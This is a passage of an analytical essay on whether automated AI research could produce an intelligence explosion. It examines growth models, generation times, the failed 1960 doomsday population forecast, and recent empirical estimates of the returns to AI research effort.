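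The principle is sound, and even Bostrom conceded that no change of this size has ever happened so fast. But a burden of proof only sets how much evidence a claim needs. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance should raise that to about 50% on seeing evidence a hundred times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The starting probability also depends on the exact claim. A singularity-like event does not require a gap anywhere near as large as the one between people and mice. If machines made research ten times as fast for six months, they would compress five years of progress into half a year, even if they then stopped improving altogether. That is still a bold prediction, but it deserves a higher starting probability than the claim Thorstad attacks.

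Thorstad next criticizes the Turing example, which he regards as the only evidence for the proportionality thesis. It is a single observation, and it shows at most that returns were high at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A sustained explosion needs high returns to continue through many rounds. He illustrates the difference with world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

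Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. One could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, as the version of the argument without general intelligence allows. But Thorstad replies that Turing's computer had no obvious design ability, and that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not small.

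These objections succeed against the example but are weaker against the thesis, which requires a limited number of rounds, not an endless trend. Even so, a hundredfold increase would take 49 rounds at 10% each, which is a lot to infer from one mathematician. The thesis is best treated as a hypothesis about AI research that nobody had tested by 2010.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons into three groups. The largest consists of plausible developments that do not amount to an explosion. Engineers probably would improve the first brain emulations, train machines on more data and run them on better hardware, but nothing shows that these gains would be large or lasting enough. The second group only restates the hope for an explosion, for example by supposing that one clever insight might suffice. The third rests on a misreading of history. Bostrom's illustration assumes that capability doubles regularly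 under constant effort, and connects this with Moore's law. But the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose many times over, so recalcitrance was rising, not falling.

This sorting is mostly fair. Bostrom's chapter describes many things that could happen, which does not show that any of them is likely. But he was more careful about the history than the critique suggests. He offered the model only as an illustration, and he conceded in a note that Moore's law looks less impressive given the growing effort behind it. He also suggested there that gains in software might make up the difference. That suggestion may be wrong, but figures for chips alone cannot refute it.

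### Can growth accelerate although ideas get harder to find?

Defenders of rapid growth have a stronger reply than any of Bostrom's examples. In standard economic growth models, output can approach infinity at a finite date even when each new idea is harder to find than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an explosion include this growing difficulty, and that in leading theories of growth, rapid progress in AI leads to runaway economic growth.

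In an economy where machines do all the work and part of their output goes into building more machines, the number of machines grows exponentially if technology is fixed, because each machine produces enough to build the same fraction of a new one every year. Better technology raises that fraction, so every discovery increases the growth rate of the workforce. Each discovery takes more researchers than the last, but the growing workforce supplies them, and in the simplest version of the model it does so however steeply the difficulty rises. Human research lacked this feedback because a richer society does not automatically produce more people. Evidence that ideas have become harder to find is therefore compatible with hyperbolic growth once machines do the research.

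This reply shows that growth need not slow down just because ideas get harder to find. It does not defend the arguments that Thorstad criticizes, because it concerns growth in output, not intelligence, and the growing workforce is made of physical machines. AI research on a fixed stock of chips gains workers only through better software, so its outcome depends on whether software improves fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. The models also tend to leave out the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth towards a vertical line is harder to achieve than such models suggest, since it requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. The time needed to build a factory cannot fall to zero. The growth models therefore make a period of acceleration credible, but they give no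 reason to expect growth to become infinite.

### Would a superior mind want a successor?

In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) doubts whether people can say what progress beyond the human level would consist of. He does not count minds as superior merely because they are faster, larger or more numerous. He can identify only one fundamental limit of human thought, the habit of dividing the world into an inner self and an outer reality. This habit leaves people stuck on questions such as whether they would survive having their minds copied into a computer. Artificial minds that regularly split and merged might never develop a firm sense of self. They could then reach the condition described in some Buddhist traditions, in which such questions no longer trouble them.

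Shanahan sees no reason why a mind of this kind would want to reproduce or modify itself. If it were the only possible kind of AI+, the explosion would stop before AI++. In Chalmers's terms, enlightenment would be a motivational defeater. But Shanahan grants that machines might reach AI++ before losing interest, and he says he is exploring a possibility, not making a prediction.

His doubts apply to a ranking that places people above mice and AI++ above people, but they hardly affect the claim about a singularity-like event. Machines that were only faster and more numerous than human researchers could still compress years of progress into months, and a company could set them to work on the next system whether or not the machines wanted a successor.

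### What argument can settle and what needs measuring

Argument is enough to support some of the premises. Designing machines is intellectual work, so machines that surpass people at all such work will surpass them at design. There is no good reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. And equal proportional gains, repeated often enough, must compound into an enormous gain.

The proportionality thesis is different, since reasoning about minds cannot show whether the next improvement is as large as the last. Nor can it show how recalcitrance changes, how much of its own development an AI system carries out, or how long each round takes. Researchers have to measure these quantities in AI research itself, because records from chip-making or drug discovery cover human work on other problems. Motivational defeaters depend instead on decisions that people, and perhaps machines,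 have yet to make.

Measurements would need to cover several rounds of improvement to distinguish a passing burst from a lasting trend. In Bostrom's example, the third doubling after the crossover would distinguish them fairly clearly, because it would come after 15 months if recalcitrance is falling and after 39 months if it is constant. If recalcitrance is falling, that doubling would come three months before the model reaches a singularity.

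## Which patterns of growth count as abrupt

Capability becomes infinite after 18 months in Bostrom's example because the system improves faster the more capable it already is. Economists usually model such feedback with a short equation, in which A stands for capability:

Rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the power p determines how much faster A grows when A is larger. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If p is ½, A rises roughly with the square of the time elapsed, which is quadratic growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If p is 2, for instance, and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and A becomes infinite after one year. Bostrom's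 example is close to this case.

When machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the power is above 1 if and only if the returns to research effort are above 1. The kind of growth to expect therefore depends on those returns, which are disputed.

The table compares five kinds of growth. Each row starts at a pace that would double A in a year if the pace never changed.

| The rate of change of A is proportional to | First doubling | Thousandfold increase | Millionfold increase |
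| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (it stays constant) | 12 months | 999 years | 1 million years |
| √A | 10 months | 61 years | 2,000 years |
| A | 8 months | 7 years | 14 years |
| A log A | 6 months | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| A² | 6 months | Just under 1 year | Just under 1 year |

In the last row, A reaches a thousand times its starting value about nine hours before the year ends, and a million times about half a minute before the end.

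Hyperbolic growth can also be less abrupt. With a power of 1.001 and the same starting pace, A still becomes infinite, but only after 1,000 years. After ten years, the growth rate would have risen by only 1%, and the curve would be practically indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential.

### When growth reaches infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord published in August 2026, asks what happens if the rate of change does not follow a power of A at all. Ord writes the rate as f(A), which can be any function. At that rate, a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains, from the starting level upwards without limit, gives the date of the singularity:

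Time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A has a mathematical singularity if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must stay above zero as A rises, since growth would otherwise stall. Exponential growth does not meet the condition because it involves infinitely many doublings that each take the same amount of time.

Growth at the rate A log A is faster than any exponential, but it is not singular, because A stays finite at every date. Under this rule, A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. After ten years at the table's pace, A would have more than 9,500 digits but would still be finite.

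This formula could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord found that Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, had preferred this formula in 2003. Kurzweil doubted that there would be a mathematical singularity because a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

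In these equations, only a narrow range of growth is faster than exponential but not singular. Multiplying by one more logarithm, to make A × (log A)², is enough for A to reach infinity within a year from the same start. But the range is wide enough that acceleration is an unreliable sign of a singularity. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would multiply by about 310 in twelve months, yet the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

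### Loops that take time

These equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but in AI research an improvement speeds up further work only after somebody has built it into a working system. Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for designing a better way to train one, to decades for inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines.

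Such waits can keep growth finite. Suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years. The instantaneous version of the same rule reached infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A never reaches infinity, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that a loop of this kind has a mathematical singularity only if both of these conditions hold, and always has one if they do:

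- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for falling short of the other.

People would find some growth without a singularity far more abrupt than some growth that ends in one. For example, if the rounds of a loop last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A would still pass 2,000 in under two years and become a 620-digit number three months later. Suppose a second loop has very slightly shorter rounds, with round n lasting 1 ÷ n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to A. This loop ends in a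 singularity after about a century, but it adds only about ten to A in its first ten years.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which programs speed up the chips they run on, meets both conditions. Its doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so speed grows without limit within 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a weaker speed-up also meets them. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

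The later doublings in Solomonoff's example pose a problem. People or machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about a day and a half for the tenth doubling, and in two minutes for the twentieth.

### A floor on the generation time

Suppose instead that each generation of chips takes at least three months to develop. The first four doublings happen as before, making the chips 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and then the speed doubles every three months. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's sum reaches infinity, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast. Growth becomes exponential instead of reaching a singularity, though at a much higher rate than before.

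If there is a minimum time per round of improvement, growth eventually becomes exponential when each round multiplies capability by the same factor, or linear when each round adds the same amount.

Growth can be fast by human standards even if there is a floor on how long each loop takes. If each loop takes one month and doubles capability, capability grows 4,096-fold in a year. If people had been doubling it once a year, the machines would make twelve years of progress in one. That is abrupt by any reasonable definition, even though the model contains no mathematical singularity.

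Growth can stay super-exponential even when each round takes some minimum time, provided that each round's gain is proportionally larger than the last. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a hyperbolic model of automated AI research, in which capability reaches infinity after about 17 months, and assumed that each improvement takes three months to deploy. With this or any other fixed delay, capability no longer reaches infinity in finite time. But it eventually squares about every 6.4 months, so a system would go from 100 to 10,000 times its starting level in that time. The numbers are illustrative, and the proof assumes that no improvement takes effect immediately.

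Machines might also keep reducing the minimum time each generation takes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, which suggests that machines could make them progressively shorter. This is a good reason to expect generation times to fall a long way, but not to expect them to get arbitrarily close to zero, as a singularity requires.

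Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and the curve flattens into an S-shape. The available chips, training data or algorithms might set that ceiling well below the highest intelligence possible.

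### Choosing a scale

All of this assumes that capability can be measured by a number, and people disagree about which number to use. Thorstad bases an objection on this choice. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks that need a lot of computing: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each task, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially, then exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power, and hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

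Ord makes a general point that answers the part of Thorstad's argument about chess and Go, though he does not discuss Thorstad. Ratings in those games are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, 800 points a hundred to one, and 1,200 points a thousand to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in its rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

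So the linear trend in ratings is not evidence of slow progress or of an explosion. Anyone who prefers to count odds has to explain why a tenfold improvement in them should make a machine even roughly ten times better at building its successor, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for that explanation. The point about logarithms also does not affect the other three tasks, because each is scored in its own way.

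Some recent models avoid the difficulty by letting A stand for computational efficiency. If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so a doubling of A has a definite meaning. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He considers it a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

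A change of scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but taking a logarithm cannot remove a mathematical singularity. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does too. A scale with a maximum value can remove the singularity, and Ord gives reliability as an example. Suppose a system does one task an hour and initially gets 90% of them right, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its average time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. That measure grows hyperbolically, while the system's success rate rises linearly from 90% to 100%.

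Physicists faced the same problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of one, in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like the time between failures in this example. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it goes, and other systems could still be far more capable.

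The year of human-led progress is a better unit for judging abruptness. If machines achieve in one month what people would have achieved in twelve, the speed-up is twelvefold whether we measure progress in ratings, odds or the logarithm of either. The drawback is that someone must estimate what people would have achieved without the machines.

### A good fit that failed

The best-known forecast of a mathematical singularity was for November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They supposed that a larger population would grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, which stop multiplying when they get crowded. Their equation made population growth proportional to a power of population size, and the power that fitted best was almost exactly 2. The resulting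 formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. It was typically off from the historical estimates by only about 7%.

The forecast also seemed to become more accurate over time. By the researchers' own calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own fit had a margin of five and a half years. They chose Friday, 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

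A quantity can keep matching a hyperbola for a generation after the process behind it has changed. The world population's growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in 1963, three years after the forecast appeared (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026). Yet the population stayed close to the curve for another three decades. In 1994 it was even ahead of the forecast (Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The real figure is about 8.3 billion (Popular Science, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

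The model left out people's decisions about how many children to have. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to bring the average family down to just over two children, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. Women now have 2.3 children on average, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, without the kind of worldwide control they proposed.

Even if family sizes had stayed the same, the population could not have kept following the curve, because there is a minimum time between generations, and pregnancy alone takes nine months. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would have had to double every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

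Population growth was also less uniform than the fit suggested. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a permanent law.

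That seems right, and it applies to any hyperbola fitted to AI progress. The fit is worth extrapolating only while separate evidence shows that gains still feed back and rounds are still getting shorter. But the failure does not discredit hyperbolic models altogether, since this one described a real acceleration that lasted for centuries and multiplied the world's population several times over.

A correct model would not give an exact date either. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random in the version of their model without a delay. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the singularity arrives between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each one doubles capability, that range widens to between about 10 and 32 months. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. An explosion driven by a few large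 breakthroughs would therefore be hard to foresee, even for someone who understood it perfectly.

### What an abrupt transition needs

A singularity-like event does not require a mathematical singularity or even super-exponential growth. Ord observes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year, and many of the same dangers would follow.

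Abruptness depends on the doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in each round. A short doubling time is not enough for a singularity, which also requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero. In the loop that adds A² once a year, the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about five weeks in the fifth, but every round still takes a year and A remains finite at any given date. Slow rounds can therefore produce an abrupt change if each brings a large enough improvement. They do give people time between improvements to examine what they have built, which monthly rounds would not.

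The fast growth must also have room to continue. Suppose people had been doubling capability every year and machines start doubling it every month. If the ceiling is 8 times the starting level, growth stops after three months, by which time the machines have made three years of progress at the old rate. If the ceiling is about 1,000 times the starting level, they make ten years of progress in ten months. Even a fairly low ceiling therefore doesn't necessarily make the change manageable.

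Finally, the pace has to rise faster than people can respond. If the climb from yearly to monthly doublings took twenty years, governments and companies would see the acceleration for most of that time and could prepare ways to limit it. If it took one year, they would have less than a third of the time the European Union took to turn its first proposal for an AI Act into law.

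## Whether automated research speeds itself up faster than ideas run out

AI research could accelerate even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a human researcher. If machines as good as human researchers came to need less computing power, the same chips could run more of them. The larger workforce would look for further efficiency improvements, and each one it found would enlarge the workforce again.

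The workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens on a research task that takes an expert a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones, and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

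Such a workforce would speed up research as soon as it started work. Whether research then kept accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, that is, on how the growth of the workforce compares with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The research equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation based on a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

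Rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing power. R is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The power λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers raise the pace of research. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace. λ is usually below 1, because teams duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the pace by only about 41%. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

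The power 1 − β (beta) determines how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If β is 0, a constant staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same staff takes twice as long to improve it by another 10%. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

With human researchers, efficiency grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing too. The returns to research effort, λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

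Automation links the two quantities. If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort equals the amount of computing power multiplied by efficiency, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

Rate of change of A = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

The constant c combines δ with the stock of chips. Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency then provides enough researchers to achieve the next doubling in less time.

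Papers on this subject use r for two different numbers. Some use it for the ratio λ/β, as Chan and colleagues do, and others for the power 1 + λ − β. Whenever one is above 1, so is the other, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the power is 1.3. Below, "returns" means the ratio.

### Two worked cases

Suppose machines take over all AI research when efficiency is growing at a rate of 1 per year. At a constant rate, efficiency would multiply by about 2.7 in a year. The table shows what happens under two sets of assumptions. "Pace" is the growth rate relative to its starting value.

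| Years after full automation | Pace if λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | Efficiency | Pace if λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 21 | 0.83 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,150 | 0.77 | 14 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.5 | 1,024 |

In the first case, the pace increases tenfold in three years, and the model diverges to infinity after 3.3 years. In the second, the pace halves in ten years. The cases differ only in how much adding researchers helps, and this difference would be hard to detect at first. After a year, software in the first case is only about a quarter more efficient than in the second.

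Returns below 1 rule out self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a great deal of change. In the second case, progress slows every year, yet by the end of the decade the same chips do about a thousand times as much work as at the start.

### Evidence from past research

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips required about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The productivity of chip research, measured as percentage growth in density per researcher, had therefore fallen about 18-fold.

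This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because the returns were well above 1. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled about four times, which implies returns of around five. Denser chips did not produce more chip designers, so chip progress did not explode. Chan and colleagues add that these figures measure research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as labour. The returns would be lower if only the number of researchers had grown.

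*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but the outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, not just whether it is above zero.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated the returns in three subfields of AI. They compared reductions in the computing power needed to train a system to a given level with the number of people publishing papers in each subfield. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so each suggests acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

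Chan and colleagues averaged the results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. From these values, they calculated that under full automation, each doubling of efficiency would raise the pace of progress by about 31%, so the next doubling would take only 76% as long. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

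By then the software would be about 360 times as efficient as at the start, so the forecast requires that much room for improvement on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have already achieved a larger gain, cutting the computing power needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But that gain came while companies were buying far more chips every year.

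This growth in computing power is probably the main reason to think the estimated returns are too high. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs and much less in small ones. Some of the gains credited to clever research may therefore have depended on bigger computers, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find less. Chan and colleagues also list errors that would make the estimates too low. Most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training, and they ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on which neighbouring fields are included.

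### The argument that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He calls this estimate tentative and asks for better data.

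One reason for his doubts is that extra machine activity seems to produce little extra research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up published in October, he points out that OpenAI was using 124 times as many tokens per researcher but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments rose as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But a count of experiments is a crude measure of research. The agents may have made each experiment more informative, and a shortage of chips may have limited how many experiments could be run.

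Naam also challenges the λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' calculation. That value implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but he finds that larger teams of AI agents gain much less on hard problems. In the clearest evidence he has found, gains are at best logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the previous one. Returns that weak could not sustain a loop in which each doubling of efficiency required a fixed percentage more research than the last.

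A λ above 1 is surprising, since most economists expect researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. But lowering λ does not by itself remove the acceleration. Steady growth in the past determines only the ratio of λ to β, so assuming a λ of 1 requires lowering β to about 0.72 to fit the same history. The returns are then still about 1.4, and the pace increases tenfold after about 23 months instead of 17.

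Naam's point about logarithmic gains is more damaging, because it would mean that the historical ratio does not apply to a workforce of millions. Chan and colleagues concede that the equation may fail for very large amounts of research labour, partly because some problems have to be solved in sequence. But the experiments with agents are inconclusive, because putting a hundred agents on one hard problem is a severe test in which they are likely to try the same things. A laboratory also has many separate questions, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of workers when their jobs are independent. The value of λ in an automated laboratory therefore depends partly on how many useful questions it can pursue at once, which nobody has measured.

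### Measuring the loop link by link

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into links and measure each by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if the product is above 1. The three links are:

- how much more efficient AI software becomes as research effort grows, which is the returns to research effort;
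- how much more capable AI becomes as its software gets more efficient;
- how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable.

The first link is close to 1 by their estimate, because both efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency multiplies by 2.7. Given these two values, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

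Actual gains appear to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was strengthening but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

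The 15% threshold is uncertain. One cited estimate, which covers the whole process of building a model, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. The returns would then be about 2.1, and the reported gains would already exceed the threshold, which would fall to about 7%.

The same framework helps explain why Naam and Chan reach such different answers. In one version of the model, the third link equals the value of an extra ECI point multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that an extra point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the model. If AI researchers accounted for 10% of spending, the loop would be five to ten times too weak, which is also Naam's range. If they accounted for all of it, the loop's strength would be between about 1 and 2, close to the range Ho and Whitfill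 found.

The companies do not publish this share, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Naam's estimate concerns a loop in which people still do much of the work, whereas Chan and colleagues ask what happens once machines do all of it. Both agree that current gains fall short of the threshold, but they still disagree about whether full automation would be enough to reach it. Naam thinks returns would keep diminishing even then. He also thinks a self-sustaining loop would probably require conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that large numbers of agents would produce them.

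Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the loop needs only one narrow ability, improving AI software. Progress in that ability could accelerate while progress in other kinds of work did not. The acceleration could also be brief if AI sped up only part of the research. Suppose a model spends half its computing power on a process that AI can make more efficient and half on one that it cannot. Even if the first process eventually needed no computing power, the model would be only twice as efficient. In both cases the loop would be real, but the acceleration would be too narrow or too brief to amount to a singularity-like event.

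### Cheaper machines and more capable machines

In the research equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds the implication implausible.

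Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that machines can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that machines can do. Each has its own returns, and whether progress accelerates depends on the weaker returns.

In this model, research needs every kind of task. If efficiency rises but capability does not, machines finish their tasks almost instantly, and the pace of research is limited by how fast people do the rest. If capability rises but efficiency does not, machines can do more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them, so the automated workforce never grows. Research can accelerate even if machines never take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

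Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. The computing power needed to reach a given standard has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. That gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers them from METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for about 46% of that growth and more computing power for the rest. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

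Efficiency is therefore probably the binding constraint. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe past research done mostly by people. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Progress accelerated in 85% of the runs in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

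The estimate of 1.07 is also fragile because it compares efficiency gains with staff growth alone, although companies gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues include that computing power and estimate that research effort grew about threefold a year. With that figure, the efficiency returns would be 0.84, and progress would slow down. It is hard to avoid choosing between these two measures of research effort, because no leading company has grown its staff while holding its chips constant.

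The finding about which constraint binds is more reliable, because both returns are divided by the same growth in research effort. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs. Impressive demonstrations of new abilities are therefore less informative than they seem. A system that can do a new kind of research adds to capability, where returns already look sufficient, but the speed of the feedback loop probably depends more on how efficiently machines do the work they have already mastered.

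### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's number is the gain in research productivity from an improvement, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

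The reproduction number includes only the gains that people and machines build into the next system. If a model proposes a hundred good ideas but its developers can test only ten, most of the potential gain is lost. A company could therefore raise its reproduction number by testing ideas more efficiently, without making its models more capable.

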